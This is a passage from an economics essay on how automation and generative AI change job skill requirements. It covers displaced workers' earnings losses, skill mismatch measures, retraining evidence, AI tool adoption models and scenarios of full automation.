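Li attributes this to the arrival of what he calls breakthrough general-purpose technologies. He identifies them from patents that differ from earlier patents, resemble later ones and receive citations from many fields. Robotic forklifts are one example. After an occupation is first exposed to such a technology, its number of mixed skills rises by about 4 percent. Li reports that in low-skill occupations, wages rise by 2.7 percent and employment by 8.5 percent within six years.

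These gains may not last. Across all occupations, employment is 7 percent higher in the first year after exposure than it would otherwise have been, but by the fifth year the difference is about zero. The wage effect fades too. Employment differed slightly between the exposed and unexposed groups in the year before exposure, which makes the estimate less reliable.

In Li's economic model, 73 percent of the rise in mixing caused by these technologies comes from skills adding more to one another's value within a job. A warehouse worker's practical knowledge, for instance, may be worth more if he can also use the stock-control software. Another 25 percent comes from changes in what it costs employers to organise jobs that use these skills. Li infers both effects from changes in skills, wages and employment.

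Li's findings for low-skill occupations look inconsistent with the Danish findings, in which production jobs disappear and their requirements hardly change. One reason may be that Li studies occupations while Hellsten and colleagues study firms, and an occupation can grow overall even if the firms that automate shrink. The technologies also differ, since many of the patents Li studies concern data and navigation.

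Skill mixing can also occur alongside simplification, since a firm may advertise for computer skills for the first time even as software lowers the level of skill each task requires. *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change* (Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo, 2026) finds that a new technology requires highly skilled workers at first, but less so as the technology ages. Skill requirements could therefore rise when firms adopt a technology and fall later.

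### When the occupation gains and its workers lose

Data on earlier technologies show a pattern like the one Freund and Mann project, in which an occupation gains while people already in it lose. In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues compare patent text with descriptions of job tasks to separate labour-saving technologies from labour-augmenting ones, then follow individual workers in US administrative data. Labour-saving technologies predict lower earnings and more job loss for all kinds of workers. Labour-augmenting technologies predict higher employment and total wages in the occupation, but lower earnings growth for people already in it, mainly older or highly paid workers.

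Changed requirements would explain this pattern. Experienced workers earn more than newcomers partly because of skills they learned on older equipment, and they lose that advantage when the equipment changes. Althoff and Reichardt's model omits this loss from augmentation.

The cost is larger for workers who also lose their jobs. *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (Braxton and Taska, 2023) measures how quickly requirements for computer and software skills grew in each occupation, using nearly all US online vacancies from 2007 to 2017. It combines this with a national survey of people who lost jobs through no fault of their own. People displaced from the occupations that changed fastest had the largest earnings losses. Braxton and Taska attribute 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change.

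Braxton and Taska explain in a summary of their work that the losses come mostly from people who leave these occupations. New jobs in the old occupation require skills these workers don't have, so they move to an occupation that still uses their skills but pays less. This is evidence for both changed requirements and mismatch after displacement, which together produce the losses. Suppose Daniel's office and its competitors all adopt new software. He might learn it gradually if he keeps his job, but if he loses his job, other employers may expect him to know it already.

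Other research puts more weight on the loss of a good match with a particular employer. Equitable Growth's *The consequences of job displacement for U.S. workers* (2021) describes Stephen Woodbury and colleagues' study of people who lost long-held jobs between 2008 and 2010. These workers' earnings fell by nearly half in the first few months and were still 15 percent lower after five years. Woodbury and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the end of valuable relationships between workers and employers.

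The two explanations partly overlap. In Lazear's theory, a match is valuable because the employer uses an unusual mix of skills that the worker has. The loss of that match would appear as a lost relationship in a comparison of employers, while some of it might appear as lost skill in a comparison of occupations. In Lise and Postel-Vinay's auction, displaced workers also lose the pay rises they gained from earlier outside offers. This loss can occur without any change in technology, and neither study isolates it.

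### How far the next job is from the last one

Gathmann and Schönberg (2010), in *How general is human capital*, find that workers who change occupation tend to choose one with similar tasks, and increasingly so as they gain experience. Skills tied to particular tasks account for up to 52 percent of wage growth. These skills carry over to other occupations that use the same tasks, so workers lose less by changing occupation than they would if their skills were useful in only one.

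The result is also relevant to how fast people forget skills. If manual skill faded within two years, as Lise and Postel-Vinay estimate, experienced manual workers would have little skill to protect beyond what they learned in their latest job.

Whether a similar job is available depends on where the worker lives. Macaluso (2023), in *Skill Remoteness and Post-Layoff Labor Market Outcomes*, measures the distance between two occupations as the average gap between their skill requirements:

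d = (1/A) × Σ |requirement in one − requirement in the other|,

where A is the number of skills. An occupation's local skill remoteness is its average distance from all jobs in the city, weighted by how many people hold each job.

Suppose a city has only three kinds of job, which require cognitive and manual skill on a scale from 1 to 7. Office jobs require 6 and 2, workshop jobs 2 and 6, and shop jobs 3 and 3. The workshop is then 4 points from the office and 2 from the shop. Its remoteness depends on the mix of jobs:

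| Share of jobs in offices, workshops and shops | Remoteness of a workshop job |
|---|---|
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.4 |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.6 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8 |

If machines halve the number of workshop jobs and offices hire as many people as the workshops lose, the city moves from the first row to the second. A workshop job becomes twice as remote, although its requirements have not changed.

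Macaluso applies this measure to laid-off workers in the NLSY79. Those whose last job was more remote than the median earned about $490 less in the month of the layoff than those whose job was less remote. The gap then settled at about $200 a month and added up to about $10,100 over four years, or about five months of a typical worker's previous income. Most of it came from lower wages in the next job, and hours differed little.

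Workers from remote jobs were also more likely to change occupation and to leave the city. *Skill Mismatch, Layoffs, and Bouncing Back* (Hansbrough, 2024) reports that they earned no less than other workers before the layoff, which makes it less likely that they were simply less able. These findings are the clearest evidence that mismatch after displacement lowers pay. They also suggest that random job offers do less harm in a city full of similar jobs, where a random offer is likely to be a reasonable one.

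Using US and French data, Bárány and Holzheu (2025) find in *The Two Faces of Worker Specialization* that displaced workers with unusual skills take longer to find a job but then earn higher wages. Macaluso, by contrast, finds lower wages and little effect on employment.

The two studies may reflect different responses to the same problem. Some specialists stay out of work longer until they find a job that uses their skills, while others sooner take a lower-paid job nearby. The studies also use different measures. Macaluso measures how much a worker's last job differs from other jobs in the city, but with only 22 broad occupation groups she cannot distinguish an ordinary production job from a highly specialised one. Bárány and Holzheu measure how much the worker's own skills differ from those common in the labour market.

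Distance alone also doesn't show whether the new job is more or less demanding. Kades (2024), in *Short n' Steep*, studies 33,848 job changes by Americans who were teenagers in 1997. People who move to jobs well above their current skills earn less than others in the new occupation, as mismatch would predict, but their wages grow faster than those of people who make other moves. These moves are rare, and the people who make them may have abilities that the skill measure misses. However, the result holds when Kades compares different moves by the same person. A long move can therefore help if it leads to a better job, but displaced workers cannot always choose one.

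### Generative AI and people starting out

The evidence on generative AI covers only a few years, and much of it comes from job advertisements. *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues, 2026), an International Monetary Fund study, finds that about one in ten vacancies in advanced economies lists at least one new skill, often in IT or AI. Vacancies that list AI skills offer higher pay. But the spread of these skills is associated with lower employment in occupations highly exposed to AI, so the workers who gain are not necessarily the ones whose jobs are changing.

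Young workers seem to be the most affected. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records for millions of American workers. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations, even after they controlled for firm-wide changes. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew, and pay changed little. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than augment them.

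*Navigating AI Driven Skill Change*, a report from the adult-education institute IAL, finds that the entry-level share of job advertisements in Singapore fell only modestly, and only in applied fields. That share can also fall when employers advertise a larger number of senior jobs, so it is weaker evidence than payroll records.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, about their use of AI chatbots and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. On average, chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours, and the estimates ruled out effects larger than 1 percent.

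Much of the disagreement could come from what the studies compare. Humlum and Vestergaard compare people and workplaces that use chatbots with those in the same occupations that don't. If all employers in an occupation hire fewer beginners because they expect AI to do the work, this comparison won't show the decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations, so they would detect it, but their estimates might also include the effects of other causes of slower hiring in fields such as software after 2022. The studies also cover different countries and dates, and both cover much weaker AI systems than those now in use.

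The age pattern differs from the one Kogan and colleagues found for earlier labour-augmenting technologies, which mainly hurt older and highly paid workers. If generative AI made their skills obsolete, experienced workers should be doing worse too. The American figures fit better with employers using AI for tasks they used to give to beginners, and hiring less instead of dismissing people, as Danish firms did with production workers.

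A beginner who isn't hired also loses the chance to learn. Payroll records can show that young people are missing out on jobs, but not how much less skill they gain as a result, because the records contain no skill tests. The loss would be smaller if they found other work that used the same skills.

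## Moving, retraining and job search when work is partly automated

People who lose their jobs to machines seldom find new ones that need exactly the skills they have. Lise and Postel-Vinay's formula for the match surplus can be used to compare imperfect matches, though Lise and Postel-Vinay do not advise anyone on which to accept.

### Three imperfect jobs

Suppose a displaced worker can take any of three jobs, and his skills match each job's requirements exactly except for one. He is 0.1 short in cognitive skill for the first job, 0.3 short in manual skill for the second and 0.3 short in interpersonal skill for the third. The jobs have the same basic productivity, and his general efficiency is 1.

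With the 2017 draft's estimates, the cognitive shortfall initially costs 3,188.5 × 0.1² = 31.9 a month. As in the surplus formula, dividing by ρ + 2γ gives the discounted total, 31.9/(0.028 + 0.016) = 725. The last column assumes that a machine takes over the job after two years:

| Shortfall | Monthly loss at first | Monthly loss after two years | Discounted total | Total if the job lasts at most two years |
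|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, 0.1 | 31.9 | 21.7 | 725 | 473 |
| Manual, 0.3 | 42.7 | 8.3 | 445 | 400 |
| Interpersonal, 0.3 | 16.1 | 15.3 | 536 | 275 |

(The draft's half-life of 7.5 years implies slightly slower cognitive learning, which would raise the 725 to about 740.)

The manual job has the largest monthly loss at first but the smallest total loss, because the worker closes half of the skill gap in about 20 months. Its monthly loss falls below the cognitive job's after six months and below the interpersonal job's after fifteen. A distance measure like Macaluso's would rank the cognitive job first because it is closest to the worker's skills, even though it has the largest total loss.

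Distance also doesn't show whether a worker exceeds a job's requirements or falls short of them. If the worker exceeded the three requirements by the same amounts, the totals would be only 12, 208 and 214. Under the published article's estimates, this contrast would be much smaller for cognitive skill. The totals also leave out the skill he would lose in an undemanding job, a loss that matters only in later matches.

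*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) describes a study of displaced workers by Neffke and colleagues. Workers who moved to jobs that demanded more skills caught up within seven years with what they would otherwise have earned, while those who moved to less demanding jobs never did. The first group may have been more capable to begin with, but the result suggests that the job most similar to a worker's old one is not always the best choice.

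Small changes in the estimates would reverse the ranking of the manual and interpersonal jobs. This would happen if the interpersonal job's basic productivity were about 1 percent higher, or if people learn interpersonal skill at 0.013 a month, a rate within the draft's margin of error that would cut that job's total to about 300. Even with the draft's estimates, the manual job is the cheapest only if it could last almost five years. A worker who expects to retire sooner, or who expects a machine to take over the new job too, should prefer the interpersonal one. The cognitive job is the most expensive of the three in both of the last two columns, but all the estimates come from men who entered work decades ago.

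### Better offers

Lise and Postel-Vinay estimate that most of the output lost to search frictions comes from workers getting the wrong offers rather than too few. An employment service that follows their model should therefore put more effort into finding suitable employers than into increasing the number of applications. This works for one worker at a time, but if thousands of clerks lose their jobs together, sending them all to the same suitable employers will not create more vacancies.

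The model also implies that a displaced worker has little reason to be choosy. The employer that hires him from unemployment keeps the whole surplus at first, so a poor match initially reduces the employer's gain rather than his. He would do much better with two offers at once. If a perfect match has a surplus of 3,722, as in Daniel's office, the manual job's surplus is 3,277 and the interpersonal job's is 3,186. With both offers, he would start the manual job with 97 percent of its surplus instead of none. Workers in the model never receive two offers together, but an employment service could try to arrange it.

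### Trials of job recommendations

If Guvenen and colleagues are right that people misjudge their own abilities, jobseekers also need advice about which work would suit them. Bächli, Lalive and Pellizzari tested such advice in *Helping jobseekers with recommendations based on skill profiles or past experience* (2025), using a randomised trial with more than 1,250 registered jobseekers in the Swiss canton of Zurich. They built an online job-search platform and measured twelve skills and traits, including reading comprehension, inductive reasoning and tolerance of stress, in everyone who joined.

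A third of the participants could search for vacancies but got no recommendations. The other two groups saw occupations ranked by one of these distances:

experience-based distance = ½ × (old job to new job, in the twelve skills) + ½ × (old job to new job, in other O\*NET ratings),

profile-based distance = ½ × (worker to new job, in the twelve skills) + ½ × (old job to new job, in other O\*NET ratings).

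Suppose a clerk is considering two occupations. Bookkeeping is at a distance of 0.2 from her old job on both sets of ratings and 0.8 from her own skills. Care coordination is 0.6 from her old job on both sets and 0.1 from her own skills. The experience-based method ranks bookkeeping first (0.2 against 0.6), while the profile-based method ranks care coordination first (0.35 against 0.5).

Bächli and colleagues followed the participants for eight months. On average, both kinds of recommendation raised the chance of finding a job, but neither effect was statistically significant. Profile-based recommendations did significantly help people whose previous job had suited them badly and who had little experience in it. One would expect these people to gain, since they have the least to lose by leaving their old occupation. But a significant effect in one subgroup is weaker evidence than a clear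 average effect.

The trial can't show whether mismatch comes from bad offers or from people not knowing their own abilities, because the recommendations both used the skill test and directed people to vacancies. It also measured whether people found jobs, which is weak evidence of how well those jobs suited them. The recommendations could probably be better, since the distances treat a shortfall and an excess of skill as equally bad and ignore how fast people learn, and none of the twelve measured items is a manual skill.

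An evaluation of an online platform for French jobseekers found no effect on how long or how widely they searched, or on their employment, according to AMSE, the economics school at Aix-Marseille University. Online advice is cheap, so it may be worthwhile even if it helps few people, but it is unlikely to be enough for most displaced workers.

### What retraining adds

*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of retraining for workers exposed to AI. It uses records of US government-funded training from 2012 to 2024 to compare trainees with similar workers who received only help with job search. For people from highly exposed occupations, training raised quarterly earnings by about $1,000 before 2020 and by $3,000 in 2022–2024. Hyman and colleagues attribute the higher returns mainly to moves into less exposed occupations, and less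 to courses that teach people to work with AI.

In an August 2025 version of their paper, Hyman and colleagues studied more than 1.6 million training spells and found that exposed workers who trained for AI-intensive occupations gained 29 percent less than those who chose more general training. They estimated that workers in 25 to 40 percent of occupations earn more if they move to more AI-intensive work.

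The comparison is not randomised, so people who choose a course may be more determined than similar people who do not. The positive returns in the earlier version came mostly from the most recent years, when employers were short of workers. The $3,000 might therefore shrink in a recession, or if many exposed workers retrained for the same occupations.

The three-job example suggests which skills are worth teaching before a worker starts a job. Because the penalty depends on the square of the gap, a course that closes half of the gap saves three-quarters of the total cost. Another option is to redesign the job so that it requires less of the missing skill. In the draft, this reduces the job's basic productivity as well as the penalty, so the best redesign leaves a small gap. The gains in surplus, before paying for the course or the redesign, would be:

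| Shortfall | Course that closes half the gap | Redesigned job |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, 0.1 | 544 | 360 |
| Manual, 0.3 | 333 | 54 |
| Interpersonal, 0.3 | 402 | 113 |

Redesigning a job for a worker who lacks manual skills has little benefit, because the worker will soon learn them. Redesign and retraining are both worth most when the worker lacks cognitive skills. But people may learn cognitive skills slowly in a classroom, as they do on the job, in which case the most valuable course would also be the longest and most expensive.

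### Why employers may train too little

In Lise and Postel-Vinay's model, part of the value of a worker's skills goes to later employers. The model does not include training courses, but the same problem should arise with them. Suppose removing the cognitive shortfall is worth 725 to the worker and current employer together, and a course that does this costs 800. The worker and employer will not pay for it, even if a later employer would gain another 200 from the skill.

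Employers may also turn down cheaper courses. Suppose a course costs 600, the employer has to pay for all of it, and the worker already receives 57 percent of the surplus, as Daniel did at the factory. The employer's share of the gain is about 310, less than the course costs, so it refuses. The worker could offer to accept lower pay during the course, but someone who has just been out of work may not be able to afford that.

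It is unclear how much training is lost this way. The draft's planner achieves only a small gain, which suggests that the value going to later employers is modest, but the planner cannot send workers on training courses.

### Matching workers to AI tools

An AI tool can sometimes fill a skill gap without the worker needing training. *The Directions of Technical Change* (Koren, Bárány and Wohak, 2026) models a worker's decision to use such a tool. In the model, the tool is free, but the worker has to spend time instructing it and checking its work. The worker adopts it if an hour spent supervising it produces more value than an hour of ordinary work.

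To see how this works, suppose a job needs writing and calculation in equal measure. In an hour, Hana can produce 2 units of writing, 1 unit of calculation, or a mixture of 1.41 and 0.71, which is the best choice for this job. (The mixture is better than two half-hours would suggest because each task has diminishing returns.) At that point, one more unit of calculation would add 0.71 to her output, and one more unit of writing would add only 0.35. Koren and colleagues call these marginal values shadow prices. At these prices, an hour of her own work is worth

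1.41 × 0.35 + 0.71 × 0.71 = 1.

Hana adopts a tool that produces 2 units of calculation per hour of supervision, because that output is worth 2 × 0.71 = 1.41, but she rejects one that produces 2 units of writing, which are worth only 0.71. For her to adopt it, the writing tool would have to produce 2.83 units an hour, over 40 percent more than she could produce if she only wrote. A colleague in the same job with the opposite strengths would adopt the writing tool and reject the calculation tool.

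The general condition is

capability × alignment > value of an hour of the worker's own time,

where alignment measures how closely the tool's mix of tasks matches the worker's shadow prices. In the version of the model with explicit formulas, the shadow price of a task is proportional to

(job's requirement / worker's skill)^(1/(γ + σ)),

where γ measures how easily the worker can switch between tasks and σ how easily one task can replace another in the job. The most useful tool therefore does what the job needs and the worker finds hard. How people spend their time is a poor guide to this, because they may spend hours on a task simply because they are good at it.

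The model may also explain why people sometimes take up a tool suddenly. If a tool is 1 percent more capable than the minimum, the worker adopts it only if its mix of tasks is within about 8 degrees of the ideal direction. This limit widens to 25 degrees at 10 percent above the minimum and to 60 degrees at double the minimum. Small improvements just above the minimum therefore make a tool useful to many more workers. The minimum is higher for a second tool, because the first has already made the worker's time more productive.

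Koren and colleagues keep each worker in the same job and leave the question of who should move for later work. Their condition still suggests that employment services should consider jobs and tools together. A tool that covers the worker's cognitive shortfall might make the first of the three jobs the best one for him, although it would also help his competitors. He might learn less too, since Althoff and Reichardt find that people gain less skill when AI makes their tasks easier. Koren and colleagues leave learning out of their model and do not test it on data.

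### Who can afford to move

Lise and Postel-Vinay's model leaves out savings, but workers with little saved may have to accept the first job they are offered. Manning and Aguirre include savings in their measure of "adaptive capacity", meaning how well workers could cope with losing their jobs. For each of 356 US occupations, they average four standardised components: workers' savings, how transferable their skills are, how densely populated their local labour markets are, and the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the average. They then convert the average into a rank from 0 to 1.

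Occupations more exposed to AI tend to have higher adaptive capacity (a correlation of 0.50). Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of the workforce, are in highly exposed occupations in the bottom quarter for capacity. These are mostly clerical and administrative jobs:

| Occupation | AI exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
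|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 59% | 14% | 1.7 million |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22% | 2.5 million |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29% | 53,000 |
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100% | 385,000 |

The count of vulnerable workers depends on the method. In a version published as a book chapter, Manning and Aguirre cover 300 occupations and count only 3.3 million. The ranks also describe the average worker in an occupation, though a secretary with large savings is in a very different position from one with none.

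Savings account for much of the finding that exposed workers can adapt. Their correlation with AI exposure is 0.59, compared with 0.23 for skill transferability, so the finding reflects workers' ability to afford a long search more than their ability to move into other jobs. Savings and other financial support protect people while they are out of work, but may not lead to better jobs. Manning and Aguirre cite research in which severance pay let people search for longer without noticeably raising their later wages, and studies in which longer unemployment benefits raised wages slightly in Austria and lowered them in Germany.

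The transferability component also doesn't account for the direction of a move. It compares the proportions in which two occupations use skills, and gives more weight to large and growing occupations. An occupation at the 40th percentile in one skill and the 20th in another is treated as identical to one at the 80th and 40th, although the second is much more demanding. A secretary's skills could therefore seem to transfer easily to a job she isn't skilled enough to get. Combining this index with measures of workers' skill shortfalls and how fast they learn each skill would give a better guide to where they could move.

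### If AI can do nearly every cognitive task

All the advice so far assumes that machines leave people a good deal of skilled work. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) considers an economy in which AI can do all valuable work, given enough computing power. He assumes that computing power keeps growing and that AI systems can control machinery for physical work.

People still earn wages in this economy because compute is scarce. If replicating an hour of someone's work takes α units of compute, that person saves α units by doing it. In the long run, someone doing work that machines also do earns

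wage = A × (largest α among the tasks the person can do),

where A is what one unit of compute adds to output. Suppose an accountant can prepare tax returns, audit accounts or reassure anxious clients, and replicating an hour of each would take 1, 3 and 10 units of compute. If a unit of compute adds $5 to output, her best choice is to reassure clients for $50 an hour. People may remain the only ones doing some work that is not essential for growth, such as crafts or hospitality, but it pays less than the compute needed to replicate it. Otherwise, machines would take it over.

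Comparative advantage therefore still determines what people should do, but the relevant comparison is with machines. A skill vector doesn't help much with that comparison, because a task that people find difficult may take very little compute. Training for a demanding cognitive job might not pay either. If AI covers every cognitive shortfall, the first of the three jobs has no mismatch cost, and cognitive skill no longer helps anyone get it. Adding search frictions to Restrepo's model would probably lower wages further. Rival employers would stop bidding for a worker once the wage reached the cost of the compute that could do the same work, and a worker without rival offers would earn less than that.

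In Restrepo's model, total wages end up at least as high as before AI, because a group of people could always split off and produce as they used to. But wages stop growing with the economy, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, doubt that workers are sure to gain, because Restrepo starts from an economy with no AI, whereas workers today would be moving from partial to full automation and might lose from that change. People who split off would also have to compete with machines for scarce materials, which Restrepo accepts would weaken the argument.

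Thompson and colleagues also argue that full automation could be far off because some abilities need enormous amounts of compute. They cite a best AI score of 16 percent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, against a human average of 62 percent, but newer models have since passed that average. Their point about cost is stronger, since employing a person can remain cheaper for years after a machine becomes able to do the task.

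How quickly workers would have to move depends on what limits automation. Restrepo finds that if compute is scarce, machines first take over the tasks that need the least compute, and people gradually shift to the others without sudden falls in pay. If compute is plentiful and automation is limited by algorithms instead, machines take over each task as soon as they can do it. People who can still do something that machines can't may earn a large premium until machines learn the last such task.

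In that second case, a long course is risky. A skill that takes seven years to half-learn on the job is a poor investment if its value may collapse in two, so short courses and quickly learned work become more attractive. Workers cannot easily insure themselves against choosing the wrong skill. Restrepo sees helping them share that risk as a central policy question, and suggests a universal income or treating compute as a public resource and distributing the returns.
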